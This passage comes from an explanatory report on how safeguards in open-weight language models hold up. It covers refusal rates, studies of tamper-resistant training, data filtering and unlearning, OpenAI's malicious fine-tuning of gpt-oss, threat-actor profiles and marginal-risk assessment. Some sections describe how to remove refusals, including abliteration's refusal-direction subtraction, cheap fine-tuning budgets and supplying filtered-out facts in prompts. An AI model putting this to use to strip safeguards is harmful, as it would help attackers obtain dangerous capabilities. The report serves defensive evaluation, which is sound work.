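Safeguards can prevent accidents, such as when someone asks about mixing household chemicals without realizing that the result is toxic. They can also stop casual misuse. A person who wants to frighten a former partner may ask a chatbot for help, get a refusal and drop the idea. Finding and running a modified model takes time and planning, which is little trouble for an organized group but may be enough to stop someone acting on impulse.

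The refusals a model ships with also protect products built on it. If a shop builds a customer-service assistant on an unmodified open-weight model, its customers can type whatever they like but can't access the weights. For them, the model works like a closed one, so the developer's published residual rate is a reasonable starting point.

Many companies adapt a model with their own data, and earlier research found that this can weaken refusals even if the data is harmless. The toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues includes training data with only safe answers so that people can test for this. A company that adapts a model can no longer rely on the refusal rate the developer measured, even if nobody meant to remove safeguards, and should run its own refusal tests before putting the product online.

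In July 2026, counterterrorism researchers published a pilot test of how 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, responded to requests for help with terrorism. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the same requests claimed to be for research. Two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The researchers sent each request once and used no jailbreaks, so a persistent user would have succeeded more often than these rates suggest.

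The same researchers have recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show whether the attacks would have failed without AI, or how many attackers used a modified model. If most used ordinary chatbots, better refusals in the models as released could have denied them some help. But future attackers may go straight to modified models if word spreads that those answer everything.

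How much the as-shipped rate matters depends on the share of harmful requests that go to modified copies. Let m be that share, s the residual rate as shipped and t the rate after removal. The overall residual rate is

(1 − m)s + mt.

The table compares two models with residual rates of 5% and 1% as shipped, assuming that both produce harmful answers to 95% of requests after safeguard removal.

| Harmful requests sent to modified copies | Overall rate if 5% as shipped | Overall rate if 1% as shipped |
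|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 14% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% |

Cutting the as-shipped rate from 5% to 1% prevents four-fifths of harmful answers if nobody modifies the model, but only about a quarter if a tenth of harmful requests go to modified copies. Refusals are still worth having in the second case, because without them the overall rate would be about 95%.

Nobody has measured m, and it surely varies with the type of harm. People who send abusive messages or try a simple scam rarely need a modified model and may not know that one exists. A group that spends months preparing a biological weapon has a strong reason to get one, and its members are also the most able to use the answers. Refusals in the released weights may therefore prevent much everyday harm but do little to prevent the rare catastrophes that account for most of the expected harm.

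## Safeguards built to survive modification

Anthropic spent about $4,400 to remove most of the refusals from GLM-5.3. A developer can try to make such modifications more expensive by making refusals harder to remove or by limiting the dangerous knowledge that removing them would expose. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has held up best so far, but undoing it still takes very little computing power.

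### Tamper resistance as a cost curve

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by modifying the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard. Tamper resistance is therefore best drawn as a curve showing how much dangerous capability an attacker recovers with a given amount of data, computing power and skill. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" (further training on chosen examples) describes one point on that curve, and means little without those amounts.

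Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *TamperBench* how much the budget matters. They applied a defense called Booster to a model with 8 billion parameters and then fine-tuned the model to answer harmful requests. The weak attack used at most 64 training steps (updates to the weights), and only 2% of its examples were harmful. With well-chosen settings, Booster cut the harmfulness of the model's answers after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whatever the settings, so a developer who ran only the weak attack would wrongly conclude that the defense worked.

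### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Refusal training leaves harmful capabilities in the model, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If the model never learned the harmful material, the attacker has to find that material and train the model on it.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. A common method, RMU, trains the model until dangerous text produces activations that point in a random direction, while other text produces the same activations as before. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original values. Tamper-resistant training also simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The best-known version is TAR.

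The researchers who proposed such defenses often reported that the defenses survived fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked them, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. AISI says that current methods can be undone in minutes with a few dozen examples.

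Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest of these later tests. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defenses, and tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it also cut the knowledge score from about 45% to 18%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

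Unlearning seems mostly to hide knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) applied RMU, an unlearning method, to models' medical knowledge and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. Their predictions of medical text improved steeply almost at once, as one would expect if most of the knowledge were still there.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the leading test of the alternative. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They used all the data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

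Their filter first used a simple search to flag any training document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to drop. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

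O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology questions from the proxy test that Dombrowski and colleagues used for the safety gap. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the ones whose answers other models could guess without seeing the question. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the unfiltered one, but did as well on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and other subjects.

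O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. This is an advantage for companies that fine-tune a model on their own data.

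Filtering failed as a safeguard when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts defeated every defense the researchers had.

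How serious this is depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. But an attacker may want a model to combine dozens of papers and spot what they leave out. Background knowledge probably helps a model do this, as it helps a human expert. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a model that lacks this knowledge but has a search tool does worse on such work than a knowledgeable one.

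### What it costs to teach the missing material

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step training run takes close to 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs $50, and that an attacker could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard for less than $100. Its 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models were originally trained on. Training a model 100 times as large on the same number of tokens would cost roughly $5,000, close to what Anthropic paid to remove GLM-5.3's refusals.

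The number of fine-tuning steps is also a poor measure of skill. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run several thousand.

Obtaining the data may be a better obstacle. The documents used in the attack came with a benchmark that cost over $200,000 to make, including the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that a dangerous one would be harder to assemble than their fairly harmless stand-in. This is plausible, but nobody has established how good the data needs to be. As with refusals, the protection lasts only until one group does the work and shares the modified model.

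For some models, the filtered-out data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text and can help design new proteins. Developers who publish such models often filter viral proteins out of the training data. The researchers trained their own models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that this filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which anyone can get from public databases, restored the lost performance. For the largest model, the computing cost $47 to $79.

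Removing only some families of viruses from the training data lowered performance mainly on those families, so the models hadn't been able to work out the missing families from related ones. Restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could therefore make filtering harder to reverse, provided the sequences aren't already widely available.

### Stronger filtering

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, so they can, for example, hide two sentences about food poisoning in a document about cooking and keep the recipe. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

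Those factors apply before anyone attacks the models, and the differences in tamper resistance are much smaller. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as a model protected by RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of success, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

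*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to filtering. Training on the filtered data pauses every 50 steps for one update that worsens the model's predictions on some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many millions of tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
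|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, suppression during training made the attack about 20 times as long as it was with filtering alone, with little loss on general text. Suppression also became more effective as the models grew, which matters because leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than those tested. Yet the attack's 2.09 million tokens are only about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's training data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than the token-filtered one. They tested one subject, with one training run for each model, and don't claim that the trend continues for larger models or dangerous subjects.

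### Decoy Direction Optimization

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defense that takes about two minutes on one chip to apply to a finished model. It protects refusals against "abliteration", the direct editing method that many people use to remove them.

Abliteration works because a model's decision to refuse depends largely on one direction in its activations. An attacker runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and subtracts the average activations:

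d = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts.

The attacker then removes whatever part of each activation points along d, and the model mostly stops refusing.

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) corrupts the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, d. It rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts also trigger a large, meaningless signal at right angles to d. If this decoy is ten times as strong as the refusal signal, the direction the attacker finds is within 6 degrees of the decoy. Removing that direction mostly removes the decoy, so the model keeps refusing.

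Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO most thoroughly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against DDO and against RepBend, a defense that needs hours of training.

| Attack | No defense | DDO | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard abliteration | 85.1% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Heretic, an automatic weight-editing tool, best of 200 tries | 88.7% | 18.0% | 1.3% |
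| Abliteration repeated for up to eight rounds, worst result | – | 65% | 58% |
| PAIR, a jailbreak that rewords prompts | 55.1% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Fine-tuning | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

DDO also kept the success rate of standard abliteration below 10% on five other model families. It is useful against someone who runs a popular script once, but much weaker against an attacker who removes one direction, measures again and removes the next. The 65% figure is for a version of DDO with more varied decoys, meant to resist this repeated removal.

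The last row of the table matters most. Muhamed and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't fine-tune, because ready-made editing tools are easier to use. But fine-tuning was the most effective kind of attack in TamperBench, and DDO leaves all the model's dangerous knowledge in place. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't get the original weights. That can hold if a developer applies DDO before release, but not if a website applies it to a model that other people have already downloaded.

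*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals, and describes a defense that changes what the model writes afterwards.

### Biology and hacking

Data removal works best when a dangerous skill depends on specific facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked for biological threats, while other researchers had little success filtering out toxic language. A model can produce toxic language or agree to a harmful request without such facts.

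Even when a safeguard targets knowledge, removing one subject can weaken a related one. Rathi and Radford's token filtering, which targeted medicine, slightly reduced the models' ability in biology, the closest subject, but not in other sciences. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic. A developer may accept a model that is bad at virology because most users won't notice.

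Far fewer people would accept a model that is bad at programming. Finding a security flaw takes the same skills as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out what happens when a program gets unexpected input. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for data filtering for this reason. Removing tutorials on writing attacks and collections of working attacks from the training data would probably make a model slower and less reliable at hacking, but the model would still understand code.

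The weakness that *Deep Ignorance* revealed is also worse for hacking. Descriptions of known flaws are public, and CAISI's Chrome tasks began with a known flaw, so an attacker can put the missing facts in the prompt. An attacker may not need expert-written data to retrain the model either, because a computer can check whether an attack works and the model can learn from practice. Biology has no equally easy test, since checking whether a protocol works requires a laboratory.

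A developer can also leave out the kind of hacking practice Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. That might make the published model worse at hacking without removing any code from its training data. How much worse is uncertain, because general programming ability will keep improving and brings some hacking ability with it.

### What developers should report

Most developers of leading open-weight models publish too little for readers to estimate how much effort it would take to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports for these models include no tampering tests. Some developers say they filter harmful content from training data, but O'Brien and colleagues report that these developers don't say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or whether the filtering worked.

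A developer who wants a safeguard to count as evidence should first report the attack budget: the number of tokens and steps, the compute used, the source of the fine-tuning data and the testers' experience. Results at several budgets are much more informative than results at one, and ideally the testers continue until the model is as capable as one without the safeguard. For a very large model, training an unfiltered version for comparison would double the cost. The developer could instead train smaller filtered and unfiltered pairs, and compare the large model with existing models of similar general ability.

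Testers also need to vary the attacks. DDO looks excellent against one attack but poor against a slightly longer version of it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that defenses built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against abliteration or against an attacker who writes the first words of the model's answer. A reasonable minimum would be harmful and harmless fine-tuning, abliteration, jailbreaks, supplying the missing information in the prompt, and combining fine-tuning with supplied information, a combination that defeated every defense in *Deep Ignorance*. For each attack, testers should try many settings and check that the model is still good at ordinary tasks. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have barely tested tamper-resistant models against some common modifications, such as merging two models or storing the weights at lower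 precision.

Finally, people outside the developer should repeat the tests with full access to the weights. AISI's safeguards researchers rate such audits, along with careful selection of training data, among the most important measures for open-weight models. The best argument for outside audits is that unlearning defenses have done well mainly in tests run by their own designers. Outside testers need access before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

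## Testing the worst case before release

A refusal test measures how an unaltered model responds. Before publishing the weights, a developer also needs to know what a capable attacker could make the model do. The most direct way to find out is to train a private copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible and measure what it can do. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning, and in August 2025 it published the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters.

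Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly estimated the risk of misuse from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, according to OpenAI's paper on the gpt-oss tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Worst-case fine-tuning tests have since spread. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat them as a necessary step before release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

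### Removing refusals and adding skill

Malicious fine-tuning can include anti-refusal training, which makes a model willing to use abilities it already has, and further training in a dangerous subject, which can give it abilities it lacked. The safety gap measures the effect of anti-refusal training. Suppose a model refuses every question in a test but knows the answers to 40% of them. Removing its refusals raises its score to 40%, and specialist training might raise it to 50%. A tester who stops after removing the refusals would miss the last ten percentage points.

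Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for ordinary science or defensive security work may also unintentionally improve its ability to do harm, because the skills overlap.

In the anti-refusal step, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on difficult science questions. They then trained the model further on specialist tasks, giving it a web browser for biology and a command line for hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

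### The biology tests

Wallace and colleagues examined whether the altered model would reach "High" capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the researchers compared the altered model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. If the altered model was weaker, it should be below High too.

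The table shows how gpt-oss performed after biology training with browsing. It combines results from the paper with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | About equal |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | Lower | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
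| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Higher |

The first test shows that refusals can completely hide a model's abilities. As released, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it scored above the experts. The two protocol tests were harder. The expert score for each is set at a level that only about a fifth of the experts beat, but on ProtocolQA every model also scored below the median expert's 42%.

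The one-point lead over o3 on practical knowledge means little, because the two models score close together in both the paper and the model card. The model card ranks o3 first on that test, probably because OpenAI used the final model for the model card and a slightly earlier version for the paper.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. However, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included long design tasks and manual testing, found o3 more reliable and thorough.

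Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models but did not fine-tune the other models. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with those models. It also favors gpt-oss in the comparison, so a model that still matches it is probably at least as capable. According to the model card, no open-weight model consistently beat the others.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so the specialist training seems to have contributed less. OpenAI had also roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training. This apparently made little difference, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by training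 gpt-oss on more biology, though they say they didn't test this. Halving the material is much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly all of it, so the two results don't conflict.

### The hacking tests

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept a separate set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on that set, according to OpenAI's model card, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

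The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to combine several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored zero unless it received hints, although OpenAI expects a security professional could solve all five.

Training helped less here than in biology, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little. Even after training, the model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. The model mostly failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

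The zero success rate on the cyber ranges is imprecise because OpenAI ran each test only 30 times. By the rule of three, 30 failures in 30 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10% on a given network. Since the model failed on all five networks, a rate that high on all five is unlikely, but an attacker with a private copy can make far more than 30 attempts.

### OpenAI's conclusion and the outside review

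OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or hacking even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, but would not significantly advance it. They say these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

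Comparing gpt-oss with o3 makes sense as a way to avoid measuring danger directly, but its value depends on how close o3 was to OpenAI's High threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and describes o3 as close to that threshold. METR reports that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The month before the release, OpenAI had also treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Because gpt-oss was only slightly weaker than o3, it had a small safety margin in biology. In hacking, OpenAI considered even its best models to be well below High, so a moderate error in the scores would have mattered less.

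METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology before testing, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can check the test scores but not whether a given score should have stopped the release.

The review improved the tests. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including better training data for finding errors in protocols and clearer reporting of refusals. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

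### From low scores to low risk

Low scores are evidence of low risk only if the testers got nearly as much out of the model as an attacker could. OpenAI has a good argument that its training was strong. It used the same reinforcement learning software as for its own leading models, which few attackers could match. The original gpt-oss had also been through so much reinforcement learning that Wallace and colleagues did not expect more of it to improve the model dramatically overall.

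The researchers also tried having several copies of the model vote on answers to biology questions, which didn't help. For hacking, they trained the model on another model's successful solutions and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

The data and tools were probably weaker than the training method. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. The hacking set, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their model also worked alone with basic tools, while earlier research had improved results by having one agent plan and delegate tasks to others. The model card says the hacking scores are likely lower bounds for this reason.

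The software around a published model keeps improving even though its weights stay the same. The browser had already contributed much of the gain in biology. In hacking, better software might prevent some of the failures that OpenAI saw, such as misjudging how long a command could run. A developer can test a model with the best tools available on release day. Because it cannot measure the effect of tools that don't exist yet, it can leave a wider margin below the threshold. The danger from old models is also limited because attackers will often prefer a newer open-weight model to an old one with better tools.

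**More attempts.** Wallace and colleagues estimated how far retrying would raise the hacking score. They modeled the share of challenges solved within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how much new attempts add. If α is 1, attempts are independent. A lower α means that the model tends to fail at the same challenges again. Fitting this curve to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

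Whether needing 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could make that many while searching a private copy of an open-source program for flaws. They expect the need for so many attempts to deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. This seems right, but an attacker can often develop an attack privately and use it on the live system only once it works.

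Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon. A model might answer them well but give poor guidance in a laboratory, or answer them badly but help in some way that nobody tested. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say their comparisons are noisy. Training the model harder can't correct the error, since it only gives a more accurate estimate of the highest score the model can reach on the same questions.

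### How the assumed attacker changes the result

A worst case is the worst that a particular attacker could do, and developers describe that attacker very differently. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and some did not describe an attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not published such descriptions.

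Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The table applies them to two imaginary attackers, a lone novice and a funded team.

| Attribute | Lone novice | Funded team |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into an existing app | Can change a model's weights |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | None | Can carry out the work and solve problems independently |
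| Organization | One person does everything | A group with a leader and defined roles |
| Equipment and facilities | Whatever the public can get | Its own purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1 million to $10 million |
| Time | Less than a month | More than six months |

To test what the novice could do, a tester might use the model as shipped, try simple prompts and stop after a few days. Testing what the team could do would require malicious fine-tuning, specialist data, good tools and months of work. The two tests can give completely different results. On the long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scores zero if the tester accepts its refusals and above expert level if the tester trains it as OpenAI did.

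The budget for running the model matters as well as the budget for training it. Zhang cites AISI's finding that models succeed more often at hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text. A test that allows only a little text may therefore be fairly accurate for the novice but understate what the team could do.

These two attackers are linked, because the team can publish its altered model and the novice can download it. OpenAI's biology test accounts for both, which is sensible for open weights. It assumes a rich and skilled attacker when training the model, but its High threshold concerns help for novices.

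Tse and colleagues argue that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, since running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. For anyone who downloads an altered copy, the main remaining barrier is the cost of running it, which varies greatly. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one specialized chip, while a model with a trillion parameters needs a server with several.

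The novice threshold leaves out the danger from skilled attackers, who may need no basic instruction but still benefit from faster planning or a second opinion. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized microbiology graduate student with a university laboratory and little money. Zhang suggests testing how much a model helps this kind of attacker with planning, using participants with expertise. A trial with beginners could show no benefit even if the model would save this student months.

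An attacker could also have more money than OpenAI assumed. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning at $1 million to $10 million, and reserves the level above that for states and groups with similar resources. The money could also come from someone with no bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights, which a malicious user could use without paying for the training. OpenAI had put that possibility outside the scope of METR's review.

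### Do test scores predict real help?

The best public evidence on this question comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use the internet but no language models, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

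Participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and supplies. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
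|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant among all participants, but the difference in growing cells was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

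Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from cutting a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Too few people finished for the trial to settle whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about two-thirds of the time. The main result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit, but stronger evidence against the idea that these models could turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks.

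The models had looked much more helpful in other tests. Participants could use o3, which had beaten experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests. Zhang also describes a March 2026 experiment in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. The two experiments used different people and tasks, but the contrast suggests that better answers translate only partly into better laboratory work.

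Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which was a particular problem in the DNA task. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than the others.

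The trial is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally no better than o3 at biology, and access to o3 and several other leading models did not greatly improve novices' performance. The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker, because they didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and the researchers had divided the work into separate tasks.

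The trial is much weaker evidence about a model that a developer might publish now. It tested models from mid-2025. The best open-weight models of December 2026 are only about three months behind the best closed ones on general ability, so they are well ahead of anything the participants used for most of the trial. People have also become more experienced with AI. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because better tools or specialized biology models could help novices more. They also did not test people who already had laboratory skills.

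A developer could run a similar trial with a maliciously fine-tuned version of its own model, but the laboratory work alone would take about eight weeks. By comparison, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Most release decisions will probably still depend on benchmarks, so occasional trials would be most useful for showing how much real help a model with a given benchmark score provides.

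## Marginal risk compared with existing models

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other tools, such as search engines. A model that gives attackers real help may add little risk if they can get the same help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge the openness of AI models by marginal risk.

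Marginal risk can look small or large depending on how a developer expresses it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the earlier invented example, a 2% increase would add $5,000 a year to the expected harm from scams and $2 million a year to the expected harm from biological weapons.

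### A six-step assessment

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models. The table shows the method's six steps for two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Hackers working alone, in small groups or for a state | Individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures |
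| 2. Existing risk | Skilled attackers already use automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one bot made over 100,000 sexualized images of women |
| 3. Existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Online platforms can take images down |
| 4. Added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Anyone can use a model that someone has fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and there are real victims |
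| 5. Ease of defense | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Some models run on a phone, so nobody can stop their spread, but platforms can remove specialized versions |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will keep misusing released models, and images may move to private channels |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

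The steps on existing risk and existing defenses prevent two common mistakes. Evaluators may judge a model dangerous because it repeats biology that is already on Wikipedia, or because it writes scam emails that spam filters can catch regardless of who wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left at least one step incomplete. Those six could still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open-weight models add to it.

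Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws is out of date now that GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws in a popular browser. Their stated assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders needs to be reconsidered. But the marginal risk of the next release isn't necessarily high, because GLM-5.3 has also raised the existing risk it would be compared with.

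Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks or count what people lose if the developer withholds the model, and that it can't cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the weights of Inkling on July 15, 2026, and of the smaller Inkling-Small two weeks later. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains the decision. Neither model was among the most capable, so the company mainly wanted to know whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

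The company's own tests covered three areas:

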